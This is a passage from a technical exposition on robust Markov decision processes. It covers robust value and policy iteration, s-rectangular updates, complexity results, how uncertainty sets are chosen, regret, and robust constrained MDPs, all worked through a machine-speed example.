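The L1 ball gives the lowest average partly because it contains both the interval set and the contamination set. A KL ball gives zero probability to next states that the nominal model rules out, because a positive probability would make the relative entropy infinite. An L1 ball or a contamination set can give these states positive probability, so a single disastrous state anywhere in the model can lower the score of every action.

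### Robust value iteration on the machine

The machine has only two possible next states, so each of these sets amounts to an interval for the breakdown probability. Suppose this probability is between 0.2 and 0.5 when the machine runs fast, and between 0.05 and 0.15 when it runs slow. The planner starts with a value of zero in both states and applies T repeatedly.

| Update | Worst-case score of fast | Worst-case score of slow | New value of Working | New value of Repair |
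|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 14.50 | 15.65 | 15.65 | 9 |
| 3 | 21.09 | 21.19 | 21.19 | 14.09 |
| 4 | 25.87 | 26.11 | 26.11 | 19.07 |
| limit | 70.26 | 70.48 | 70.48 | 63.44 |

At the first update, both next states have a value of zero, so the breakdown probabilities don't matter and fast is better because its reward is higher. From the second update on, Working has a higher value than Repair. The worst case is therefore when both breakdown probabilities are at their upper limits, so the lower limits of 0.2 and 0.05 don't affect the result, and slow is better at every update.

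Always running fast still guarantees 68.97, but always running slow now guarantees 80/1.135 = 70.48. The robust policy is therefore to run slow, whereas running fast is better in the nominal model. Running fast earns 2 more at each working step. In the nominal model it adds 0.2 to the breakdown probability, so it is the better choice unless Working is worth at least 2/(0.9 × 0.2) = 11.1 more than Repair. The gap is only 7.87. In the worst case, running fast adds 0.35, which lowers the threshold to 6.35. The gap under the robust policy is 7.05, so running slow is better.

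Starting from zero, 85 updates guarantee an error below 0.01, about as many as the nominal model needs. Grand-Clément gives a test that doesn't require knowing v* in advance. If another update changes no entry by more than ε(1 − γ), every entry is within ε of v*. The worst-case value of a policy that is best against such a table is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the optimum, which is 18ε for the machine. This bound is cautious, since the machine's policy is already optimal after two updates, when its values are still far from their limits.

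Some inner problems, such as the one for a KL ball, only have approximate numerical solutions. If the resulting error in each update is at most δ, the values end up within δ/(1 − γ) of v*, because every later update shrinks the earlier errors.

### Robust policy iteration

Value iteration improves a table of values and reads off a policy at the end. Policy iteration works on the policy directly.

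1. Compute the worst-case return of the current policy from every state.
2. In each state, switch to the action with the highest worst-case score against those returns, unless the current action is already as good.
3. Repeat until no action changes.

Suppose the planner starts by running fast. The worst-case returns are 68.97 from Working and 62.07 from Repair. Using these values, running slow for one step scores 69.14, so the planner switches to slow. The returns rise to 70.48 and 63.44. Running fast for one step now scores 70.26, which is less than 70.48, so the algorithm stops.

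Each round of policy iteration multiplies the gap between the policy's guarantee and v* by at most γ, as Grand-Clément shows, and often shrinks it much further. But each round takes a lot of computation, because finding a policy's worst-case return means solving nature's MDP. Modified policy iteration, which Kaufman and Schaefer adapted to robust problems in 2013, saves time by evaluating each policy only approximately. According to Ho and colleagues, it can be many times faster than value iteration.

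Exact evaluation is also possible for many sets. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, considers sa-rectangular sets in which each U(s, a) is a polytope described by linear inequalities. The worst-case return of a deterministic policy π is the largest table v that satisfies

v(s) ≤ r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′) for every state s and every p in U(s, π(s)).

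Each state has infinitely many of these conditions, one for each p. They all hold if the condition for the worst p holds, and linear programming duality turns that condition into a short list of linear inequalities with a few extra variables. The evaluation then becomes a single linear program of reasonable size.

With this exact evaluation, Pérez shows that policy iteration finds an optimal policy after a number of rounds that grows as

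S² (A − 1) / (1 − γ) × log( S² / (1 − γ) ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. For two states, two actions and γ = 0.9, the precise bound is 148 rounds. The machine needed only two.

### Why s-rectangular updates cost more

An s-rectangular update has to find the planner's action probabilities and nature's choice together, because the best choice for each depends on the other's. It therefore can't score each action separately.

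Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann's 2018 paper reduces this to a search for a single number. It assumes that nature has a budget κ in each state, which limits the total change it can make to the actions' nominal probabilities. For any target score u, we can calculate the smallest change to each action's probabilities that lowers its score to u. If these changes add up to no more than κ, nature can hold the planner to u whatever the planner does. The value of the update is the lowest u for which this is true. Bisection finds it by testing the target halfway between one that is within the budget and one that isn't, then repeating with the half that contains the answer.

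The earlier machine example with a shared fault has this form, and nature's budget is 0.3 of added breakdown probability. At the optimal state values, adding 0.1 to either speed's breakdown probability lowers that speed's score by 0.616.

| Target score | Added to fast | Added to slow | Total | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 0.122 | 0 | 0.122 | yes |
| 68.44 | 0.212 | 0.088 | 0.300 | yes, exactly |
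| 68 | 0.284 | 0.159 | 0.443 | no |

The answer is 68.44, the same value the fair coin guaranteed in the previous section. The same calculation shows that the coin must be fair, because extra breakdowns do the same damage at either speed. If the planner chose one speed more often, nature would use more of its budget there. In general, an action whose score falls faster per unit of budget should have a proportionally lower probability.

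Without such a method, a planner has to give each state's problem to a general solver. In Ho and colleagues' 2018 tests with L1 sets, bisection was usually 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than Gurobi, a leading commercial solver. On random problems with 200 states and 200 actions, it was up to 49,000 times faster. Bisection still took about ten times as long as an ordinary update.

Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, extend the idea to many other ways of measuring nature's budget. For each action, their algorithm solves a projection problem, finding the distribution closest to the nominal one that brings the score down to the target. Each problem involves only one action, so solving it quickly makes the whole state's update fast. They designed fast methods for weighted L1 and L2 distances, relative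 entropy, and the Burg entropy, which is relative entropy with p and p̄ swapped.

| Measure of nature's budget | Operations to update all states |
|---|---|
| none (ordinary MDP) | AS² |
| weighted L1 distance | AS² log S |
| relative entropy or Burg entropy | AS² log A |
| weighted L2 distance | AS³ |

These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors that depend on the required accuracy. The best earlier method for weighted L1 distances needed about S times as many operations, and a general interior-point solver needs about A³S³ in practice. With the 2026 methods, an s-rectangular update takes only a logarithmic factor more operations than an ordinary one, except for the L2 distance.

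The methods require the budget to be a sum of separate amounts for each action, so they don't cover s-rectangular sets that link the errors for different actions in more complicated ways, such as some ellipsoids.

### How hard is an exact solution?

Value iteration finds an approximate answer in polynomial time if γ is fixed. But the number of updates grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ), so even a γ with few digits, such as 0.999999, can take millions of updates. Ordinary MDPs don't have this problem, because linear programming solves them in polynomial time for any γ.

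Pérez asks whether some policy in a robust MDP has a worst-case return of at least a given threshold. For sa-rectangular sets made of polytopes, this question is in NP, meaning that a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. The proof is a deterministic policy, and the computer checks it by solving a linear program for its worst-case return.

Pérez also proves that the question is at least as hard as solving a parity game. In a parity game, two players move a token around a network of numbered nodes forever, and the winner depends on whether the largest number that keeps coming up is odd or even. Researchers have found nearly polynomial algorithms, but whether a polynomial one exists is a long-standing open problem. An older result converts a parity game into a game with discounted payoffs. That game can be written as a robust MDP in which the planner plays one side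 and nature the other, with each U(s, a) containing every distribution over the positions nature may move to. A polynomial-time algorithm for robust MDPs with any γ would therefore also solve parity games in polynomial time.

This is much weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. Parity games are in both NP and coNP, so a "no" answer also has a short proof, and few researchers expect such a problem to be NP-hard. The same is true of sa-rectangular robust MDPs when the input lists all the corners of each polytope, according to earlier work that Pérez cites. A polytope can have exponentially more corners than inequalities, though, and people usually specify it by its inequalities.

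For s-rectangular polytopes, Pérez only shows that the question is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This class contains NP and is probably much larger. The proof for the sa-rectangular case doesn't carry over because the best policy may need irrational probabilities. Pérez instead expresses the question as a statement about real numbers and uses a general algorithm for deciding such statements.

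If γ is fixed, the exact problem can be solved in polynomial time for sa-rectangular polytopes, because the bound on the rounds of policy iteration is then polynomial. Two other papers strengthen this result for particular sets by giving strongly polynomial algorithms, whose number of arithmetic operations depends only on the numbers of states and actions, not on how many digits the probabilities have. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) covers sets that limit the largest change in any single probability, and *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) covers both these sets and L1 balls. The second paper's proof fixes the planner's policy and runs policy iteration for nature, using fast methods for the inner problem instead of a linear program. Pérez's algorithm is not known to be strongly polynomial because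 it relies on linear programming, for which no strongly polynomial method is known.

### Why the ordinary linear program does not carry over

An ordinary MDP has a second linear program, the dual of the one over occupation measures. It minimises the sum of v(s) over all states, subject to

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every s and a.

Together, these conditions say that v ≥ Tv for the ordinary operator, and v* is the smallest table that satisfies them. The same is true of the worst-case operator, since the argument uses only monotonicity and contraction. But with the worst-case operator, the tables that satisfy v ≥ Tv may no longer form a convex set. For each action, v(s) only has to be at least as large as the worst-case score, so the inequality only has to hold for one p in U(s, a). That p can differ between tables, so the tables allowed for each action form a union of half-spaces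 rather than a single half-space.

The machine example shows this with breakdown intervals of 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.05 to 0.15. The optimal table, with 70.48 for Working and 63.44 for Repair, satisfies v ≥ Tv. So does a table with 118 for Working and 128 for Repair. Repair is worth more than Working in the second table, so nature sets the breakdown probabilities to their lower limits. Halfway between the two tables, Working is worth 94.24 and Repair 95.72. Running fast then has a worst-case score of 95.08, which is more than 94.24, so the midpoint violates v ≥ Tv. In this example, we could rule this out in advance by requiring Working to be worth more than Repair. In a large model, the planner usually doesn't know which next states are worse until the model has been solved.

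Reversing the inequality and looking for the largest table with v ≤ Tv doesn't help. For a given choice of actions, the tables that satisfy the inequality for every p form a convex set. But the inequality has to hold for only one action in each state, so the full set is again a union, which need not be convex. Fixing the policy removes the choice of action, which is why evaluating a policy is a linear program and finding the best one isn't.

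For sa-rectangular polytopes, Grand-Clément describes a linear program that avoids this problem by using a separate set of variables for each deterministic policy. Its optimal value is correct, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so the program probably has no practical use.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2022), in *On the convex formulations of robust Markov decision processes*, found the first convex formulation whose numbers of variables and constraints grow only linearly. They change the problem slightly by subtracting a penalty from the planner's score when the action probabilities in a state are far from uniform. The penalty is the relative entropy between the two, divided by a number b. With this penalty, the planner's best score against fixed probabilities has a simple formula,

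(1/b) log [ average over actions of exp( b × score of the action ) ],

which is close to the highest score when b is large. The next step is to replace v(s) by x(s) = exp(b v(s)). An average of next-state values then becomes a product of powers of x, with exponents that add up to γ. Such a product is concave in x because γ is below 1. Averaging over actions and taking nature's minimum keep it concave, so the condition that x is at most its own update describes a convex set. The planner can find the largest such x by convex optimisation and take logarithms to recover v.

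The values this gives are never above v*, and they fall short by at most

log A / ( b (1 − γ) ).

A larger b brings them closer but makes the numbers in the program enormous. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 for the machine, b must be about 69. The reward of 10 then enters the program as exp(693), which has about 300 digits, and x(Working) has more than 2,000. Ho and colleagues call the formulation remarkable because it might eventually lead to a polynomial-time algorithm for robust MDPs, but they note that its exponentially large coefficients make it inefficient for now.

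## How is an uncertainty set chosen, and how cautious does it make the policy?

The algorithms in the previous section take the uncertainty set as given, but a planner usually has to build it from data. A larger set is more likely to contain the true kernel, but it lowers the guarantee. The machine's operator estimated a breakdown probability of 0.3 for running fast, with a standard error of about 0.1. If the interval extends one standard error either side of the estimate, running fast guarantees 73.53, just above the 73.39 from running slow. If it extends two, running fast guarantees only 68.97, so running slow becomes the robust choice.

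### Building a set from counts

Suppose the data contain n steps that start in state s with action a. The set U(s, a) is usually centred on the empirical distribution p̂, where p̂(s′) is the share of those steps that led to s′. The planner chooses a distance, here L1, and needs a radius ξ such that the true distribution p lies within ξ of p̂ with probability at least 1 − δ.

The L1 distance is twice the largest gap p̂(B) − p(B) over all groups B of next states, because the largest gap comes from grouping the states whose probabilities p̂ overestimates. For a single group, p̂(B) is the average of n independent outcomes that are each zero or one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for such averages, limits the probability that it exceeds p(B) by ξ/2 or more to exp(−nξ²/2). With m possible next states there are 2ᵐ − 2 groups to check, leaving out the empty group and the full one. Adding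 up their probabilities and setting the total equal to δ gives

ξ = √[ (2/n) log( (2ᵐ − 2) / δ ) ].

This covers one state-action pair. To cover all SA pairs at once, the planner replaces δ with δ/(SA), so that the chances of missing each pair add up to at most δ.

A model with 50 states and four actions has 200 state-action pairs. If each pair can lead to ten next states and the data contain 1,000 transitions from each pair, the radius that covers one pair's true distribution with probability 0.95 is 0.141. Covering all 200 distributions at once with the same probability raises the radius to 0.174, only 24 per cent more, because the radius depends on the number of pairs only through a logarithm. The number of next states matters more. If every pair could lead to any of the 50 states, the radius for covering all 200 would be 0.293. Halving any of these radii takes four times as much data.

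A radius of 0.174 lets nature move 0.087 of the probability to the worst next state at every step, and the losses accumulate. With γ = 0.9, a policy's guarantee can fall below its nominal return by up to 0.79 (9 × 0.087) times the difference in nominal value between its best and worst states.

The machine broke down in six of twenty fast steps, so the same formula allows the breakdown probability to be up to 0.304 above the estimate, and running fast then guarantees only 64.80. The interval is wider than two standard errors because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every sample size and every true probability. Two standard errors rely on a normal approximation, which is rough for twenty observations.

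### A valid guarantee without the true kernel

A policy achieves its guaranteed return if the set contains the true kernel, but it can also do so even if the set doesn't contain it. Suppose that robust planning produces a policy and a table v of guaranteed values. By the monotonicity argument from the previous section, the policy achieves at least v if, for every action it takes, the true expected next value Σ p(s′) v(s′) is no lower than the lowest expected value over the set. In the machine example, Working has a higher value than Repair, so the guarantee holds as long as the true breakdown probability is no higher than the set's upper limit.

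If the table v is fixed, the planner only has to bound one average for each state-action pair, rather than check 2ᵐ − 2 groups of next states. In the 50-state model, Hoeffding's inequality allows for a shortfall of 0.064 times the range of v, regardless of the number of next states. The L1 ball allows for a shortfall of 0.087 times the range with ten next states and 0.147 times with 50.

Because v comes from the same data as p̂, the bound for a table fixed in advance doesn't apply. The L1 ball avoids this problem by covering every possible v. A Bayesian planner instead starts with a prior distribution over kernels and updates it with the data. Given the data, v is a known table of numbers and only the kernel is uncertain, so the planner can calculate the probability that the true expected next value falls below the set's minimum. If this probability is too high for some pair, the planner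 enlarges that pair's set, solves the problem again and repeats the check with the new v.

If the machine's operator starts with a uniform prior, six breakdowns in twenty steps make it 95 per cent likely that the breakdown probability is below 0.487. The guarantee for running fast then rises from 64.80 to 69.51. Part of this improvement comes from dropping the lower limit, but a one-sided Hoeffding bound would still be 0.574. The rest comes from using the exact posterior, which makes the guarantee only as reliable as the prior.

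### How many samples does robust learning need?

The sets described so far shrink as data comes in. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, consider a set of fixed size, which protects against differences between a simulator and the real environment. The planner knows the size but has to estimate the centre. They draw the same number of samples for every state-action pair, put a ball of radius σ in total variation distance around each empirical distribution, and run robust value iteration.

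With rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed to get within ε of the best worst-case return grows as

SA / ( (1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, σ) ε² ),

leaving out constants and logarithms. An ordinary MDP needs SA/((1 − γ)³ε²). The two rates are the same for σ up to 1 − γ. Above that, robust learning needs fewer samples, by a factor of σ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.2, it needs about a twentieth as many. Chi and colleagues credit this result to Shi and coauthors, who also proved a matching lower bound.

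The robust problem is easier to learn because nature can send the process to the worst state with probability σ from anywhere, which makes the starting state matter less. The values of any two states differ by at most 1/(1 − γ + γσ), or 4.8 in this example, whereas in an ordinary MDP they can differ by up to 100. Errors in the estimated probabilities therefore have less effect.

This advantage doesn't extend to every distance. Under the χ² distance, which divides each squared change by the nominal probability, robust learning can be much harder than ordinary learning for some radii. Rare events are probably the reason. With a χ² radius of 1, nature can raise a next state's probability from 0.0001 to about 0.01, so the planner must estimate the probabilities of events that few samples contain. Tight sample bounds for broad families of distances are still an open problem.

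### Worst cases that cannot occur together

The most common complaint about rectangular sets is that they make policies too cautious. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, give the example of a doctor choosing drug doses, where the states are a patient's health scores. The transitions from every score depend on the same facts, such as the patient's genotype and how well the drug works. With a rectangular set, nature can make the drug effective at one score and useless at another if that hurts the policy most. In the earlier example with states A and B, treating the two states separately guaranteed nothing, although the planner could actually guarantee 0.25.

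Even when the errors are independent, the worst case in a rectangular set can be a very unlikely combination of them. If a planner estimates ten breakdown probabilities from separate data, the chance that all ten estimates are more than two standard errors too low is below 10⁻¹⁶. The worst-case kernel may still put all ten probabilities at their upper limits.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lₚ Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares this to putting a ball in a box. A disc fills 79 per cent of the square around it, but a ten-dimensional ball fills only 0.25 per cent of its box, and the rest of the volume is mostly near the corners. The difference in returns is smaller than the difference in volume, but still large. If ten errors matter equally and their effects add up, the worst corner of the box lowers the return by √10 times as much as the worst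 point of the ball, or about 3.2 times.

### Shared factors

Goyal and Grand-Clement's remedy is to build every transition distribution from a few shared factors:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ(s′), summed over i = 1, …, r.

In the r-rectangular sets mentioned earlier, the weights uᵢ(s, a) are known, and nature picks each factor wᵢ separately. Goyal and Grand-Clement gave an efficient algorithm for these sets and proved that a deterministic stationary policy is optimal. In their two numerical examples, the resulting policies had better worst-case and nominal returns than policies from an s-rectangular set.

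The algorithm works because, for a given table v, the choice of each factor with the lowest Σ wᵢ(s′) v(s′) is the worst one for every state and action at once. This also explains the earlier result that replacing a factor set with a larger, rectangular one doesn't change a policy's worst-case return. The better returns in the numerical examples must therefore come from allowing smaller changes to each distribution, and a rectangular set with the same limits would have done just as well.

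All of this assumes that rewards don't depend on the next state. If they do, the same next state can be bad after one action and good after another, and nature has to trade these off. Grand-Clément proves that computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy is then NP-hard, even with a single factor. Earlier papers had presented r-rectangular sets as tractable, but this result shows that tractability requires the assumption about rewards. It doesn't contradict Goyal and Grand-Clément's theorem, because their rewards depend only on the state and action.

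The proof, which Grand-Clément says ChatGPT found, uses cliques, groups of nodes in a network where every two nodes are linked. Each node is a state, there is only one action, and nature picks one distribution p that applies in every state. Moving between linked nodes earns 0, and any other step, including staying at the same node, earns 1. Nature minimizes the return by spreading p evenly over the largest clique. If that clique has k nodes, the process then earns a reward only when it stays at the same node, which happens with probability 1/k. Computing the worst-case return would therefore also give the size of the largest clique, which is NP-hard to find.

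With rewards of this kind, memory can be useful even with a single factor. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the process has two states, and the planner bets at each step on whether it will stay or move. A correct bet on staying earns 0, a correct bet on moving earns 1, and a wrong bet earns −1. With γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy guarantees a return of −3.33. A policy that plays the same way for two steps and then chooses its bets according to where the first step led guarantees −2.66.

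### Limiting how often the kernel can deviate

Another way to rule out unlikely combinations is to let nature depart from the nominal model only a few times. This is the "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice" model. The planner knows how many departures nature has left, j, and treats it as part of the state:

v(s, j) = max over a of the smaller of

- r(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) v(s′, j)
- r(s, a) + γ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) v(s′, j − 1),

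where P̂ is the nominal kernel. When j is zero, only the first line applies. Nature can save its departures for later or use one now.

Suppose the machine's nominal breakdown probability is 0.3 when it runs fast, and nature can raise it to 0.5 on a limited number of steps. When the machine runs slow, the probability is always 0.1.

| Bad steps allowed | Best speed | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|
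| 0 | fast | 78.74 |
| 1 | fast | 77.32 |
| 2 | fast | 76.11 |
| 5 | fast | 73.43 |
| 6 or more | slow | 73.39 |

The operator should run slow only if there could be six or more bad steps. Under the ordinary robust model, which doesn't limit their number, running slow is always the better choice.

The k-rectangular model extends this idea to problems with a finite number of steps in which the process visits each state at most once. A set is k-rectangular if, whatever the transition probabilities turn out to be in some of the states, at most k different sets of possibilities remain for the others. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, and allowing at most K departures gives k = K + 1. If the state also records which set remains, there are at most k times as many states, and the usual recursion works.

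The main drawback, as Grand-Clément points out, is that the planner has to observe the probabilities nature used. The machine's operator sees a breakdown but can't tell whether its probability was 0.3 or 0.5. The model makes more sense when each departure has a visible cause, such as a power surge. For some sets, k is also too large for the enlarged problem to be practical. It is unclear how to extend k-rectangularity to infinite horizons.

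### One budget for the whole kernel

Kumar and colleagues instead limit the total size of the errors. They require the whole kernel, treated as one long list of numbers, to be within an Lₚ distance of β from the nominal kernel. For p = 2, the set is a ball, and a large error in one place leaves less room for errors elsewhere.

This set is a non-rectangular union of infinitely many sa-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the budget among the state-action pairs. For a given division, the worst-case kernel shifts every next-state distribution in the same direction k, by an amount that depends on the pair's share of the budget. The worst-case return is then the nominal return minus a penalty that depends on the direction, the division and quantities from the nominal model. Nature chooses the direction and division that maximize this penalty.

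Kumar and colleagues argue that the known hardness proof doesn't apply to their sets, because it needs sets with many separate linear constraints. That doesn't establish that the problem is easy, and they describe these sets only as "potentially tractable." They also report that their algorithms for evaluating a policy do much better than brute force, but evaluation is only part of finding the best policy. The method also assumes a budget small enough that no probability can become negative, which excludes models with nominal probabilities of zero, such as the machine's chance of staying in Repair.

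### Kernels drawn at random

In a distributionally robust MDP, a new kernel is drawn at every step from a distribution that the planner knows only to lie in some set. (Chi and colleagues use the same name for ordinary robust MDPs.) Grand-Clément shows that if the draws are independent across steps and states, and the planner doesn't see them, only the average kernel matters. If the set of possible averages is closed and convex, the problem is equivalent to an s-rectangular robust MDP over that set, so the usual algorithms solve it.

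This helps when individual steps vary a lot but the planner knows the average fairly well. Suppose the breakdown probability when running fast ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 from step to step, depending on the material, but its average is between 0.25 and 0.35. The operator then only has to plan for 0.35, and running fast guarantees 76.05. However, the worst case can still combine the worst averages from different states. The result also requires the kernel to be drawn afresh at each step. If it is drawn once and kept, the problem is intractable in general, even when there are only two possible kernels and the planner knows their probabilities.

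### Choosing between equally robust policies

Several policies may have the same worst-case return but different returns under other kernels. To choose between them, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, look for a robustly optimal policy that is also "best-effort", meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every kernel in the set and strictly better under at least one. They prove that every s-rectangular problem has such a policy.

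In their example, a process starts in a state with no reward and can move to one with a reward of 1. One action gets there with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case, ξ = 0, every policy returns 0, so all policies are robustly optimal. But the second action is better for any other ξ. At ξ = 0.25 and γ = 0.9, it returns 4.50, compared with 2.90 for the first. Only the policy that always takes the second action is best-effort.

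To find such a policy, Abate and colleagues first run robust value iteration. They break ties between policies by running it again with only the tied actions, against the best-case kernel. They settle any remaining ties by how quickly the return changes as the kernel moves between its worst and best cases.

They tested the second step with PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, on grids where a robot could choose between a fixed chance of slipping and an uncertain one that was never worse. When the input listed the better action second, PRISM chose it in only about 22 per cent of states, because it tends to keep the first optimal action it finds. The second step raised this to 100 per cent. With 10,000 states, it increased the running time from 49 to 54 seconds.

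The rule has little downside, but it helps only when policies tie exactly. If the breakdown probability for running fast can be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, running slow is the only robustly optimal policy, so it is best-effort even though running fast would earn more under most kernels in the set.

### Regret instead of worst-case return

A different criterion compares each policy with the best that was possible under the same kernel. The robust regret of a policy π is

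max over P in U of [ best return under P − R(π, P) ].

With the same interval, running slow has a regret of 18.35, because running fast would have returned 91.74 if the breakdown probability were 0.1. Running fast has a regret of 4.43, which occurs at a probability of 0.5. The stationary policy with the least regret runs fast with probability 0.80 at each working step and has a regret of 3.72. Its guaranteed return is 69.68, lower than the 73.39 from running slow, but it returns 77.78 if the estimate of 0.3 is right. The operator accepts a somewhat lower guaranteed return to avoid a much larger loss when breakdowns are less likely than feared.

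Regret is harder to compute than worst-case return. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that checking whether a policy's regret is below a threshold is coNP-hard even for sa-rectangular sets, and that finding the lowest regret is both NP-hard and coNP-hard. Computing regret requires finding a kernel that lowers one policy's return more than another's, and both returns may depend on the same transition. The transition probability that maximizes regret can even lie inside its interval rather than at an endpoint. In one of their examples, two policies differ in return by x(1 − x)/(4 − x), where x is an unknown probability. The difference is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, and largest at x = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54.

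Engelen and colleagues also suggest preparing several policies in advance and choosing between them during use. Their example is an actuator with an unknown level of slip p. The planner picks a calibration c between 0 and 1, in steps of ⅛, and the actuator works with probability 1 − (p − c)². A single calibration of ½ has a regret of ¼. With 0, ½ and 1 available, the regret falls to 1/16, and with five evenly spaced calibrations it falls to 1/64. These figures assume that the planner always ends up using the best of the available calibrations.

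Learning can improve the return under the true kernel even if the set is rectangular and convex, though it can't improve the worst-case guarantee. In a simulated data centre with 330 states, the largest regret Engelen and colleagues found among 1,000 sampled environments was 14.28 with one policy, 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. Returns could be as high as 2,080, so even the single policy lost less than 1 per cent. After 10,000 trial runs, the selection method recommended the best of the ten policies in only about half the tests, although its other recommendations were nearly as good.

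## Why have constrained and robust MDPs mostly been studied separately?

An optimal policy for a constrained MDP often uses up its cost limit, which leaves no room for errors in the transition probabilities. With a repair limit of 1.5, the machine's operator runs fast with probability 0.480 and spends exactly 1.5 under the nominal model. If the true breakdown probabilities are at the upper ends of the earlier intervals, 0.5 for running fast and 0.15 for running slow, the same policy spends 2.23, almost 50% over the limit, and its return falls from 76.17 to 69.66. Robust planning alone isn't guaranteed to prevent this overspending, because it protects only the reward.

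### Limits that hold under every kernel

A robust constrained MDP judges the reward and every cost at its own worst case. If R(π, P) and Cₖ(π, P) are the return and the costs of policy π under kernel P, the problem is to

maximise over π: min over P in U of R(π, P)

subject to max over P in U of Cₖ(π, P) ≤ dₖ for k = 1, …, K.

Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) motivate this form in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with a drone that runs out of battery and crashes because the real environment differs from its training environment. A policy that solves the problem meets its limits and earns at least the guaranteed return under every kernel in U. The kernel that gives the lowest return may differ from the one that gives the highest cost. Only one kernel can be true, so the two worst cases may never occur together. But the limits must hold under every kernel because the planner doesn't know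 which one is true.

The machine is an easy case because more breakdowns both lower the return and raise the repair cost. Whichever stationary policy the operator uses, the kernel with both probabilities at their upper ends is the worst for both, so the operator can fix that kernel and solve an ordinary constrained MDP. Running slow, which is the robust policy even without a limit, then costs 1.19, so the limit of 1.5 no longer affects the choice. No policy can now meet a limit of 1.0, although the operator could meet it under the nominal model.

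### Two lines of research

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) write in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* that researchers traditionally addressed constraints and uncertainty separately. Wang and colleagues also described work on combining the two as limited. In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) trace the combined problem back at least to two papers from 2020, decades after Derman's 1970 chapter on constraints and Satia and Lave's 1973 paper on uncertain transitions.

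Constrained and robust MDPs have plausibly been studied separately because they started from different questions and relied on different tools. This is an inference from their origins, since these papers document the separation but not its causes. Much of the work on constraints came from network engineers, who had several conflicting goals and a model they were willing to trust, while work on robustness began with doubts about estimated probabilities. Research on constraints mainly used linear programming, and research on robustness mainly used Bellman's recursion.

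The mathematical difficulty of combining the two models probably explains less of their early separation than it might seem to. The results below on this difficulty all date from 2022 or later, and Wang and colleagues report that they at first expected strong duality to carry over from constrained MDPs. If specialists still expected that in 2022, the difficulty probably had not been discouraging researchers since the 1970s. It does help explain why progress has been slow since researchers began trying to combine the models.

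### Each method needs what the other problem takes away

A constrained MDP can be solved with a linear program because the return and the costs are all linear in the same occupation measure. A robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set can be solved with a Bellman recursion because one policy is best from every state. Kitamura and colleagues compare the methods with guarantees for each problem, and their result for these two is as follows.

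| Problem | Linear program over visits | State-by-state recursion |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary MDP | works | works |
| constrained MDP | works | fails |
| robust MDP, rectangular set | fails | works |
| robust constrained MDP | fails | fails |

The recursion fails under constraints because an optimal policy can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, as in Haviv's example. To see why the linear program fails under uncertainty, suppose there are only two kernels. The same policy visits states at different rates under each, so the planner needs two tables of visits, μ₁ and μ₂, each with its own balance equations. So far everything is linear. But the two tables must also describe the same policy, which means that in every state they must give each action the same share of the visits:

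μ₁(s, a) / m₁(s) = μ₂(s, a) / m₂(s),

where m₁(s) and m₂(s) are the total visits to s. Clearing the fractions leaves products of unknowns on both sides, which a linear program can't handle. Without this condition, the planner could use one policy to earn the reward and another to meet the limit.

Grand-Clément and Petrik's formulation of robust MDPs is convex in transformed state values rather than in visits, and Kitamura and colleagues point out that this makes constraints hard to add.

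### One price, two worst cases

In an ordinary constrained MDP, a Lagrange multiplier λ can replace the limit, which changes the reward to r − λc. Giving this reward to a robust MDP solver does not solve the robust constrained problem, because the solver searches for a single kernel that is worst for the combined reward.

Suppose that a system takes one step. With probability q, it lands in a state that earns 10 and costs 1, and otherwise it earns and costs nothing. The planner knows only that q is between 0.2 and 0.6. The reward is lowest at q = 0.2, where its expected value is 2. The cost is highest at q = 0.6, where its expected value is 0.6. At a price of 1 per unit of cost, the two worst cases together give a score of

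2 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.4.

The combined reward is 10 − 1 = 9 with probability q, so its worst case is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, at q = 0.2. The solver therefore subtracts an expected cost of only 0.2, when the expected cost could be three times as high. If a safe option earned 1.6 at no cost, a planner using the combined reward would choose the risky system, while one that calculated the worst cases of reward and cost separately would choose the safe option.

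The combined score can never be lower than the separate one, because one kernel chosen for two purposes can't do more damage than two kernels each chosen for one. The scores are equal when the same kernel is worst for both purposes, as it is for the machine. Zhang and colleagues use another such case. They take a contamination set, in which nature may send the process to any state with probability β, and assume a fail state where the process stays forever and earns nothing. Their constraints require a minimum amount of some benefit, and the fail state provides none of that either. Sending the process there is therefore the worst case for both the reward and the benefit.

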